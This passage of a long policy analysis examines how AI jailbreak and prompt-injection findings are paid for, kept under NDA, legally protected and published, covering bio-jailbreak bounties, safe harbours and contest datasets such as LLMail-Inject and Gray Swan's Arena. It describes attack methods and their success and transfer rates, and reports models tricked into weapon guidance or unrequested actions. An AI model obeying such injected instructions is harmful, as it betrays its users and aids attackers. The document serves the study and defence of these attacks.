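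HackerOne's terms are also lopsided on this point. Both the 2025 and 2026 versions forbid hackers from using the platform to build a competing product, while the new licence lets HackerOne develop products using what hackers submit. A platform understandably wants to stop rivals from copying it, but hackers have much the same interest and the terms include no matching clause for them.

One hacker's refusal to take part will hardly slow the tools' development. Developers can learn from public reports, their own tests and other people's submissions, and XBOW was built outside HackerOne. Refusal would work only if many hackers acted together, and each would have to give up bounties now for an uncertain benefit later. Negotiating the price and terms of reuse is therefore more promising than seeking a ban.

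### Would the remedies work?

An opt-out works best when a company uses reports for retrieval, because it can delete a report from the database or mark it as off limits. It works badly for training a model, because the training may be over by the time a hacker objects. A company should therefore ask permission before training on a report, and treat no reply as a refusal.

HackerOne's existing controls are for customers. An administrator can switch Hai off for the customer's own staff, but HackerOne still uses it to sort reports. The company also says that if it ever considered training language models on confidential customer data, it would do so only "with customer permission", but it makes no similar commitment to ask the hacker who wrote the report. Letting researchers refuse training and product development would not delay their reports, whereas letting them refuse all AI processing would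 be impractical, since reports that no agent may read would have to wait in a separate and probably slower queue.

A separate payment would put a price on reuse. Daniel might receive $500 for his refund flaw and be offered another $50 to let the company train AI on the report. If the company doesn't think the report is worth $50, it can choose not to train on it. Hackers who need the money would nearly always accept, so they would have little real power to refuse, but they would at least be paid for a use that now earns them nothing. The company would have to limit payment to valid, original reports, or people would use AI to mass-produce training material.

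Separate payment makes less sense for a game, even a very successful one. If a tenth of Lakera's reported price were divided evenly among 80 million attack patterns, each would be worth about 38 cents, so a player who contributed thirty would get around $11. A few very active players might earn a decent amount.

A revenue share would suit private test sets better, because the company can record which attacks it uses each time, and small shares can add up when it reuses them. Suppose Gray Swan charged a developer $50,000 (an invented figure) for a test with the 2,679 attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and gave a tenth of the fee to the attacks' authors. Each attack would earn about $1.87. If the company sold 78 such tests, one for each model report in its tracker, each attack would earn about $146, compared with the average of $4.63 that the contest paid per success.

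Revenue shares are much harder to calculate for techniques. According to The CyberSec Guru, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins has described a future in which the platform applies a researcher's new technique across many customers' systems and pays the researcher for the wider effect. HackerOne has not introduced such a scheme. To do so, it would have to decide what to pay when three people discover the same technique independently, or when an AI system finds it without their help. When a model has trained on thousands of reports, there is usually no reliable way to measure how much any one report contributed to its success.

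A fixed bonus for each technique the platform decides to automate would avoid most of these calculations. The company would announce the amount in advance, pay the first person to submit the technique, and accept that it will sometimes pay too much or too little. Hackers would still depend on the company to admit that it had used their idea, so someone outside the company would need to check its records.

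## Permission to test and freedom to publish

Hackers who think a company has reused their work or graded it unfairly may not be free to say so in public. Many programmes let people attack a system only if they keep quiet about what they find, and the rules on when they can disclose it differ a good deal.

An embargo on publishing a flaw ends when the company has fixed the flaw or on an agreed date, usually 90 days after the report, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Until then, the finder could traditionally warn other affected companies in private.

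Some contests forbid sharing until the organiser has awarded the prizes, as Gray Swan's Arena terms did before October 2026. This stops rivals from copying a winning attack, but it does little for safety, because the organiser may award the prizes before anyone has fixed the flaw.

Some NDAs have no published end date, including those OpenAI and Anthropic use in their bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon.

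### OpenAI's bio bounties

OpenAI announced the first round in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) on 17 July 2025. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. Applicants gave their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI required everyone it accepted to sign an NDA covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", where completions are the model's answers.

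OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the rewards and the NDA but added that the winning prompt must not trigger the company's moderation. Applications were open for three weeks, so anyone who found a jailbreak a month later could no longer apply. In its April 2026 bounty for GPT-5.5, OpenAI cut the questions to five and no longer listed the $10,000 prize. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

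On 9 July 2026, before that round had finished, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. People can now apply at any time by submitting their name, affiliation and experience. They still have to sign an NDA, but this time OpenAI did not describe what it covers.

When OpenAI announced the later rounds, it did not say whether anyone had won an earlier one. It may have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded and it wanted people to try harder, or because some had and it wanted more of their work. Outsiders can't tell which, and anyone who knows is probably bound by the NDA.

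### Anthropic's three sets of rules

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released. It said it limited the number of participants so that it could give timely feedback, but that does not justify keeping the programme secret. Four days after the round ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a successor programme.

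Anthropic lets participants in its current bounty for biology jailbreaks say that the programme exists and that they were selected for it. They need permission to reveal the test questions, details of the classifiers, the names of other participants or any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones".

The rules for ordinary security flaws are closer to an embargo. Anthropic says in its policy that it supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. But researchers have to wait for written notice before publishing, and the policy sets no deadline for sending it.

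Anthropic's newest channel, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, is much more open. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), anyone can submit a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

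Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who work in AI safety research, think outside pressure explains the difference. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic needed to show that it handled such reports well. That is plausible, but the subject matters too. Anthropic notes that security experts have long considered responsible publication of software flaws a net benefit, since it helps defenders more than attackers. It would be hard to say the same of instructions for making a pathogen, because human vulnerability to disease can't be patched like a software flaw.

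### The case for secrecy

A biology jailbreak prompt may be harmless once the developer blocks it, but a model's detailed answer about a weapon stays dangerous for as long as the science is right. Sponsors also need to keep the test questions out of training data, as Gray Swan does with its benchmarks.

A jailbreak prompt is dangerous until the developer blocks it, and remains dangerous afterwards if it works on other companies' models. Some of the people who would use such a prompt are already looking for one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to design explosives and plan attacks.

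Under Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, publication alone can raise a jailbreak's severity rating. One of the scale's four scores measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the maximum, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Anthropic may also raise the overall rating if it has no prospect of a fix. The score is sensible as an estimate of today's risk, but a sponsor shouldn't use it to judge how badly a defence failed, because an NDA would then make every failure look less severe.

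How long the secrecy needs to last depends on how fast developers can fix jailbreaks. Google has said that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, an embargo of a few months would usually be enough. If Google is right, the full text may have to stay secret for years, but users and governments would have even more reason to know that the weakness exists.

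### What an NDA can hide

An open-ended NDA lets the sponsor decide what the public learns about the sponsor's failures. Developers like to report that their models withstood outside testing, so they have an incentive to call a successful jailbreak minor. They also grade the submissions themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. A participant who thinks a rejection was wrong can't show the prompt to an independent expert without breaking the NDA.

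Developers may not want a clear record of what they have been told. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a company's own records of a risk could later help people sue it for negligence. This is a possible motive for burying a report, but it does not prove that any company has done so.

Participants also lose a way to show their skill. Suppose Daniel, the freelance tester from earlier sections, wins $35,000 from Anthropic. He can tell a prospective client that he was selected for the bounty, but he needs permission to say that he won. Without it, the client can't distinguish him from a participant who found nothing.

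NDAs may also leave other developers exposed. If Daniel's jailbreak also works on two competitors' models, it is unclear whether either company's NDA would let him warn them. Anthropic tells people who find ordinary security flaws that they can report similar ones elsewhere, but its biology bounty has no such exception.

Some capable people may refuse to sign an NDA. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the NDA in the GPT-5.5 round, and one who was interested in the subject called signing it "a lot to ask". Forum comments don't show how many skilled testers stayed away. People who refuse to sign can still post their jailbreaks on social media, which the NDA is supposed to prevent.

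### Three compromises

A sponsor can let participants say that they found a jailbreak without revealing how it works. After its February 2025 challenge, Anthropic named the winners but described their methods only in general terms. If a participant could say "I found a universal jailbreak in this model, and the developer accepted it in June", attackers would learn little except that a jailbreak was possible.

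Describing the technique is riskier, since a skilled attacker can learn where to start looking from even a general description. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers publish an outline of the technique after a fix or a reasonable delay. They also want regular statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. These statistics would be hard to trust if a developer compiled them alone and the only people who could correct them were under NDA.

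A fixed end date would put pressure on the developer. With a 90-day embargo, someone who reported a jailbreak on the last day of the GPT-5.5 round could have spoken about it from 25 October 2026. But if the developer still had no fix by then, publishing the full prompt would endanger people who had nothing to do with the delay. A fixed date therefore suits disclosing that the jailbreak exists, perhaps with a short outline. The prompt should stay secret until it no longer works on any major model, and the dangerous answers should never be published.

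Finally, participants could report to an independent organisation as well as to the sponsor. The CERT Coordination Center has done this job for ordinary software since 1988. It takes reports, arranges fixes among the affected companies and publishes advisories, so no company can suppress a finding forever if the center also has it.

In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, an early-stage system for reporting AI flaws (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). It prepares a single report for all the developers and public bodies that a flaw concerns. Contacting a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more, whereas FLARE-AI's shortest form has six required fields. At launch, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

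An independent recipient would need biologists to judge the answers. It would also need very good security, since a collection of working jailbreaks would be worth stealing. And it wouldn't help people whose NDAs forbid them to use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want NDAs to allow reports to governments and to other affected developers. That exception would place little burden on sponsors and seems the easiest of these changes to defend.

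### Testing without an invitation

People outside the private programmes don't have to sign an NDA, but they usually lack permission to test. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

Getting such answers from a model normally breaks its developer's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking and similar tests, even by researchers acting in good faith. The companies could close researchers' accounts or sue them.

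Researchers are probably more likely to lose their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and a ban may also cover the person's credit card and email address. A researcher who uses the same account for other work could lose much more.

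Longpre and colleagues based their account of how researchers respond on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. They point out that this method misses people who were too afraid to start testing, so the account can't show how common such fear is.

Hacking law is a less predictable risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits and prosecutions over unauthorised access to a computer, but how it applies to attacks on AI models is complicated. OpenAI has already used a similar idea to defend itself against a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, arguing that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

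In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, warned in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist advice, for example, may not be doing security research. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing or protect researchers from other countries' laws. Some material, particularly certain images and videos, can be illegal to generate whatever the purpose.

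### The Copyright Office's decision

Researchers also worried about section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The software in an AI system may be copyrighted, so a jailbreak might have counted as circumvention. A group that included HackerOne and academic researchers asked for an exemption covering good-faith research on whether AI systems are trustworthy.

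In October 2024 the head of the Copyright Office, the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing it, but mostly for reasons that favour researchers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considers three kinds of barrier:

- **Accounts.** Someone who logs in with valid details doesn't circumvent the login system, even if they opened the account to break the terms of service. Hacking the login system could be circumvention.
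- **Rate limits.** A limit on how fast people can send messages asks them to hold back, whereas an access control requires them to supply something, such as a password. Researchers who slow down to stay under the limit are complying with it.
- **Safeguards.** Filters and safety training let through an almost infinite variety of prompts, so they don't control access in the legal sense. The system also appears to process a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt.

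The Register concluded that researchers' real problem was the companies' control over their own services, which an exemption would not change. The Librarian of Congress accepted all the Register's recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

The security industry treated the refusal as good news. Alger (2024), in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, quoted Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, who said that good-faith researchers no longer had to fear using the techniques the Register had discussed. This is a little too optimistic, because the Register relied on a limited record and courts don't have to agree. The U.S. Copyright Office found that opening accounts in breach of the terms falls outside section 1201, but added that this was "not an approval of this conduct". Companies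 can still close accounts or sue under other laws.

### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies solve most of these problems with two promises. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It treats their work as authorised under hacking law, waives any terms of service that would forbid it, and makes their good faith known if someone else sues them. In a technical safe harbour, the company promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise these testers' accounts, to offer a proper appeal, and to restore accounts it suspended by mistake.

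In return, the researchers must report flaws promptly, protect users' privacy, avoid disrupting the service, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period. After that, they can normally publish. This would give them more freedom than the biology bounties do, although they would not be paid.

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals posing as researchers would not be protected, because protection would cover only people who had followed the rules, and a court could check this afterwards. Checking afterwards works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because a company that sees someone asking about nerve agents has to decide quickly. They suggest that universities or charities could vouch for researchers in advance. This would favour people with the right connections. The Melbourne lawyer who performed best on the original Arena would probably have had to rely on appealing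 any ban.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by many of the same people, extends the plan to cover what happens after someone finds a flaw. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the paper combines safe harbours with a standard report form and a central body that passes reports to every affected company and tracks the response. FLARE-AI grew out of this work.

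Companies have only partly adopted safe harbours. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's disclosure policy promised not to sue people who researched security flaws in good faith. The policy excluded adversarial testing of models, but Anthropic also invited people to email it about jailbreaks. Someone who reported a jailbreak this way could not be sure that the promise covered the testing they had done to find it.

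HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if others bring claims over authorised work. The safe harbour explicitly covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, but it applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls. A shop that runs its chatbot on another company's model therefore can't give permission on that company's behalf.

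HackerOne did not name any adopters at the launch. By default, new programmes on its platform get its older safe harbour, which covers ordinary security research, but they have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's disclosure programme, which closed to new reports in May 2026, lists the older protection, but the entry for the AI version is blank.

A safe harbour may protect researchers less than it appears to, even when a company has adopted one. HackerOne advises that a company shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and that it can't withdraw protection retroactively. Yet Anthropic's programme had HackerOne's older safe harbour while its own policy left good faith to Anthropic's "sole determination". In a dispute over good faith, a researcher would not know which rule applied.

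A safe harbour also doesn't necessarily include the right to publish. On HackerOne, publication depends on the customer's policy, so a company could promise not to sue Daniel for testing its model and still refuse to let him talk about what he found.

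## Publishing or withholding the results of a challenge

A participant who is free to publish can reveal only their own attacks. The organiser has everyone's, along with a record of which ones worked on which models, and decides who else may see them.

### What organisers have released

Microsoft's email contest, LLMail-Inject, led to the most complete release. Entrants wrote emails that tried to get past defences such as filters and make a simulated AI assistant send a message its user had not asked for. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 distinct texts. According to *LLMail-Inject*, the organisers published every submission, along with the contest software, most of the defences and a record of how far each attack got. They couldn't release one commercial filter, so they published its result for each submission.

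The organisers chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the data, even commercially, as long as they keep the copyright notice. They had told entrants in the contest rules that Microsoft might put their texts into a public dataset without asking them again.

Learn Prompting, a company that teaches people to use AI, runs the HackAPrompt contests. The first, in 2023, produced over 600,000 prompts, and the organisers released an anonymised dataset (Learn Prompting's *Inside HackAPrompt 1.0*, 2024). The second, in 2025, had several tracks. One, with a $65,000 prize pool, asked for jailbreaks about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and explosives (Learn Prompting's *4 New CBRNE Challenges + a $65,000 Prize Pool*). Learn Prompting also announced a track on agents.

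HackAPrompt has published every submission to another track, named after Pliny, who had made publication a condition. That dataset has about 16,900 rows. In June 2026, it and the 2023 dataset were the only two that HackAPrompt listed on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. Submissions to the weapons and agent tracks had apparently not been published. An organiser has an obvious reason to keep weapons jailbreaks private, but the reason is less obvious for attacks on agents, as Microsoft published such attacks in bulk.

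Lakera, the company behind Gandalf, released part of the data from a newer version of its game. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking Agent Backbones* that 947 players produced 194,331 distinct attacks on simulated agents. The researchers reran the successful attacks on seven models and chose the 210 strongest for a benchmark called b3. They published the benchmark's software and a weaker set of attacks, but kept those 210 private. The public attacks score 0.18 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 for the private ones. Before the release, Lakera contacted the affected developers so that they could patch their models.

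Gray Swan has released less. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* announced a plan to publish the test cases from the company's 2025 challenge, but *LLMail-Inject* lists the data as unreleased. Gray Swan released the attacks from the later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in tiers.

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for AI models, decides case by case how much to publish. Thal (2026) explains in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* that most of 0DIN's public records name the affected model, the kind of flaw and the person who found it, but leave out the attack itself. A small vetted set also includes the full prompts and the model's responses. 0DIN updates the collection weekly and plans to add full prompts as more findings pass its review.

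| Event | What the public got | What others got | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 600,000 prompts, anonymised | Nothing extra announced | MIT |
| HackAPrompt 2.0, Pliny track | All submissions | Nothing extra announced | Described as open source |
| HackAPrompt 2.0, other tracks | No dataset by June 2026 | Not announced | None |
| LLMail-Inject | All submissions, contest software, most defences | Nothing extra announced | MIT |
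| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | Statistics and a few examples | Private leaderboard | None |
| b3 | Software and weaker attacks | Developers: warning before release | Not specified in the paper |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Software and 95 attacks | Partner developers: attacks on their own and open-weight models. UK AISI and CAISI: everything | Not specified in the paper |
| 0DIN | Summaries of most findings, full prompts for a few | Threat feed for security teams | CC BY 4.0, which requires credit |

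A release that looks complete may be only a sample. *LLMail-Inject* counts Gandalf among the fully public datasets, but the 279,000 prompts that Lakera released are about 0.35% of the 80 million attack patterns that Check Point advertised.

### The argument from transfer

The main argument for withholding comes from tests that Dziemian and colleagues ran after the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use tools such as email or shopping services, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. The researchers tried the benchmark's 2,679 attacks on the competition's 13 models and two others.

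The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. The attacks on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They often worked on other weak models.

Publishing an attack on the best-defended model may expose other companies' products. Even if Anthropic fixed Opus before the attack was published, its competitors' customers would still be at risk. An attacker with the 44 texts would also have less need to find out which model a company's assistant runs on. These risks are probably why Gray Swan published only attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model.

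The transfer figures probably overstate the danger to real products. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation up to the attack and knew which action they had to trigger, while real attackers usually have to guess. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off the extra filters that some of them put around their models. Since 44 attacks are a small sample, each percentage could be off by about 15 points either way. But an agent may read thousands of emails or web pages a day, so even an attack that rarely works can do damage.

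Publishing the 95 attacks was not entirely safe either. Dziemian and colleagues tried each attack only once per model, so some might work on closed models with more tries. All 95 had also succeeded against Qwen, so the choice of which attacks to publish did not protect Qwen's users. Gray Swan could reply that anyone can download Qwen and search for attacks in private, so publishing a few adds little risk.

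The selection also makes the public set nearly useless for testing closed models. A developer who ran the 95 attacks on a closed model from the competition would probably see a success rate close to zero and learn nothing about its weaknesses. The b3 release has the same problem to a lesser degree.

### When a test becomes training material

A published test can also leak into training data, which is why Gray Swan keeps its test items private. The leak can be accidental, because developers train models on text from the web and may not notice that it includes a copy of the dataset. Bazinska and colleagues gave a similar reason for withholding their strongest attacks.

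Training on published attacks can be reasonable, and LLMail-Inject recommends its data for this purpose. It is a mistake, however, to then measure success with the same attacks or close copies of them. LLMail-Inject suggests splitting the data by team and by contest phase, since one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. This works for a careful researcher, but a customer reading a developer's test results usually can't tell whether the developer did it.

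*AprielGuard* (2025) reports that the filters it compared caught anywhere from none to all of the Gandalf attacks. Such results on public data can be hard to interpret, because a perfect score could mean that a filter is excellent, that it flags nearly everything, or that its makers trained it on the same prompts.

A private benchmark avoids this problem, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs it. If an automated judge wrongly counts some attacks as successes, outsiders cannot read the transcripts to find the mistake. Bazinska and colleagues ranked 34 models using attacks kept private by Lakera, a company that sells protection for AI systems. Lakera has no obvious reason to favour one model over another, but it benefits if models in general look vulnerable.

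Withholding also makes it harder for competitors to build similar products. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from the Arena. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection AI commissioned Gray Swan to test its model with Shade before release. A competing security firm, or a university group that wanted to offer the same test for free, can't train an attacker on the withheld attacks. Safety may still be the real reason for secrecy, but an organiser that profits from secrecy shouldn't decide alone how long it is needed.

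### What the published attacks revealed

After the LLMail-Inject email contest, its organisers replayed the attacks on models that entrants had never targeted. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with extensive reasoning. They succeeded 32% of the time on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection.

These results showed that the models were much less safe than older public tests had suggested. SecAlign had let through fewer than 5% of the attacks in those tests, and GPT-5 at most 0.2% in the tests that involved agents. Many of the older benchmarks combine a few fixed templates with many tasks. The contest entries were far more varied, and some read like ordinary office email. The two kinds of test differ in other ways too, so the gap in results doesn't measure the effect of variety alone.

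Some of the attacks also worked outside email. When the organisers gave the same texts to a simple data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o, 37% succeeded. After another model rewrote the texts for new goals, 28% got an agent to upload a file and 45% got it to delete calendar entries.

The researchers also used the data to test defences. A commercial text filter caught only 60% to 68% of the first phase's attacks that had triggered the email tool, depending on the filter's version, while a language model acting as a judge caught 99.4%. Combining several defences raised the figure to 99.8%. But when the researchers tried a combination on 1,000 real emails from Enron, it wrongly flagged 10% of them, which would be far too many for most offices.

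The organisers ran all these tests themselves and could have done so without publishing any attacks. The replays are better evidence for the value of keeping and reusing varied attacks than for the value of publishing them.

Publishing the results lets others check them or build things the organisers didn't think of, as outsiders have begun to do. *CourtGuard* (2025), for example, used LLMail-Inject in work on a prompt injection detector that people can run on their own computers. The small team behind it could hardly have recruited the challenge's 839 attackers itself.

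Publication can also help attackers. The organisers had GPT-5.4 sort successful entries into 12 families of technique and use them to write 500 new attacks. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. A criminal with the public dataset could do much the same. The organisers did not report how many working attacks the model could have written without the dataset, so it is hard to tell how much the dataset contributed.

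The results of Microsoft's contest were unusually suitable for publication. In most levels, contestants had to make the assistant send the word "confirmation" to a fixed address, so the texts contain no dangerous knowledge. By contrast, a full record of a weapons challenge would include the models' dangerous answers.

### Sharing attacks during the contest

An organiser could also let participants see each other's attacks while the contest is still running. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani, who also co-wrote the TopCoder study on contest size, tested the effect of sharing solutions during a contest in a field experiment published in 2015. They invited programmers on TopCoder to write software for analysing the genes of immune cells. Over two weeks, 733 people took part and 122 of them submitted a total of 654 solutions. Boudreau and Lakhani divided the participants into comparable groups.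 In some groups, everyone could see and reuse the others' solutions as they came in, while in the rest, solutions stayed secret until the end.

Compared with secrecy, openness reduced active participation, effort and the range of approaches people tried. The average solution was still better, because participants dropped weak approaches and improved the ones that had already scored well.

A better average was a clear gain in the genetics problem, but it often wouldn't be in red teaming, because a sponsor learns little from 300 polished versions of one trick. Keeping submissions secret until the close therefore seems right for most challenges. It also protects participants like Daniel, the freelance tester, who might lose a first-finder prize if others could copy his idea within minutes.

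In the second phase of its contest, Microsoft blocked the attacks from the first phase and close paraphrases of them, so entrants had to find new ones. This gave Microsoft some benefit from the earlier attacks without narrowing the search. An organiser that runs a series of contests could publish each round's attacks and block them in the next.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of publishing after a contest, when all the work is done. People who know that their attacks will become public might still save their best ideas for a private bounty. The prospect of publication evidently didn't stop 839 people from entering LLMail-Inject, though nobody can tell what, if anything, they held back.

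### Contests that require openness

The US defence research agency DARPA required finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, to publish their systems under an open-source licence. The systems used AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Four of the seven were available on the day DARPA announced the winners in August 2025, and the others were due to follow. First prize was $4 million, so the winners were well paid for publishing their systems.

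The systems also discovered 18 real flaws in widely used software, which the organisers reported privately to its maintainers. DARPA published the tools, which anyone can use for defence, but not flaws that were still unrepaired. An AI challenge could likewise release its testing software, as Gray Swan did, and its judging code immediately, and handle the attacks separately.

OpenAI asked entrants to be open about their attacks in a 2025 contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The contest offered ten $50,000 prizes for finding harmful behaviour in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. Each team could submit up to five issues, each with a report that let others reproduce it, and had to upload its findings as Kaggle datasets, according to *Red‑Teaming Challenge*. On Kaggle, private files attached to a public entry in such a contest normally become public after the deadline.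 OpenAI also promised to publish an evaluation dataset based on the findings it could confirm.

Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced its first bio bounty, with an NDA that covered every prompt and answer. The subject and the type of model each explain much of the difference. OpenAI can block a jailbreak in ChatGPT, so keeping the jailbreak secret gives it time to do so. It can't recall copies of gpt-oss-20b that people have already downloaded, and anyone can study those copies unsupervised or train away their safeguards. Secrecy is less useful for such a model, and the companies that build products on it need to know its weaknesses.

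Not every attack on an open-weight model is fit to publish. An attack may also work on closed models, and people running old copies of the model may never hear of the problem. But the developer has less reason to insist on an NDA when it has no fix to wait for.

### Delays, requests and tiers

The simplest compromise is a fixed delay. The organiser might promise to publish everything a year after the contest, and participants could hold it to that date. This is becoming more practical because contests now repeat, and an older round matters less as a secret test once newer ones exist. Gray Swan, for example, held its indirect prompt injection competition in late 2025 and several times between early 2026 and August, and each round produced new attacks.

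An attack's age is not a reliable sign of how dangerous it still is, however. When Dziemian and colleagues ran their benchmark on Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a large improvement, but more than 400 attacks still worked. An organiser should therefore retest old attacks before publishing them, trying each one several times on the major models still in use. It could release those that fail and review the rest every few months. This costs money, but Gray Swan already tests new models regularly.

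Access on request lets a researcher with a good reason get more than the general public. Gray Swan offers to run its full benchmark for people who ask, so they receive a score without seeing the attacks. A score is enough for a developer who wants to compare two versions of a model, but researchers who want to train a detector or check whether the judge made mistakes need the attack texts, under an agreement not to pass them on.

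Whoever grants such requests has a lot of power, especially if the applicant is a competitor or a critic. Large companies and famous universities would also get approval more easily than independent researchers, who include many of the people who supplied the attacks. Published criteria and a deadline for decisions would help. UK AISI and CAISI could decide on requests for the Arena's data with less of a commercial interest than Gray Swan. CAISI plans to use its copy partly to advise on the design of future competitions, but has not offered to share the data.

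Tiered release seems the most sensible approach for attacks that still work, but the Arena's tiers had an odd result. Each partner company received only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, so the developers of weaker closed models didn't automatically get the 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, even though these often worked on their models. Those developers would probably have learned the most from these attacks. Developers that weren't partners got no special access.

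Gray Swan may have wanted to avoid exposing companies' weaknesses to competitors. That is understandable, since companies might otherwise refuse to take part. It could still give each developer every attack that worked on that developer's model in the transfer tests, whichever model the participant had originally attacked, without revealing where the attack came from. Developers outside the partnership could receive the same data if they agreed to use it only for repairs, much as software companies receive private warnings about ordinary flaws.

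### Should participants get the data?

Participants have a better claim to the results than most outsiders, because they wrote the attacks. Many also entered to learn. If the organizer withholds the results, a losing participant may never find out what the winners did differently, and someone like Pliny may refuse to take part.

Giving the whole collection of attacks to every participant would nearly amount to publishing it. The 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge had almost 2,000 participants, many of them known to the public only by pseudonyms, and one leak would make the collection public. If people knew they would receive all the attacks, some would sign up just for that and submit nothing of value. Full access for participants therefore makes sense only for data that is safe to publish.

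A personal report would be much less risky. Suppose Marta's twelfth attack is one of the 2,679 in the benchmark. Gray Swan could tell her that it was selected, that it later worked on six other models, and which general technique it resembled. She would learn more from this than from a place in the ranking, and Daniel could show his to a client. The organiser already has the information, so preparing the reports would take little work.

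Even this carries some risk. Marta would know that her text works on six more models, and a dishonest participant could use that knowledge. The organiser could give only the number of models at first, and name them once their developers have had time to respond.

Some participants will want less published. If Daniel hopes to sell his attack, a public release under the MIT licence destroys most of its value, and removing the text afterwards wouldn't recall copies others had already made. Organisers should therefore state before the contest whether they will publish the attacks, when, and under which licence. Microsoft's rules permitted a public dataset but set no date. Participants in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge could read about a planned release that, according to *LLMail-Inject*, never took place.

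## Anonymity, identity checks and credit

Pliny the Liberator has built a reputation under a pseudonym. The Latent Space podcast disguised Pliny's and John V's voices when it interviewed them. But a company that hires Pliny presumably has to know Pliny's real identity to pay them.

A participant can therefore be anonymous to some people and not to others. On Gray Swan's Arena, the public sees a username, while Gray Swan holds the account details and winners' payment details. The company whose model is being attacked may not need those details. In OpenAI's bio bounty, OpenAI selects the participants and knows their names from the start, but the public may never learn who they are.

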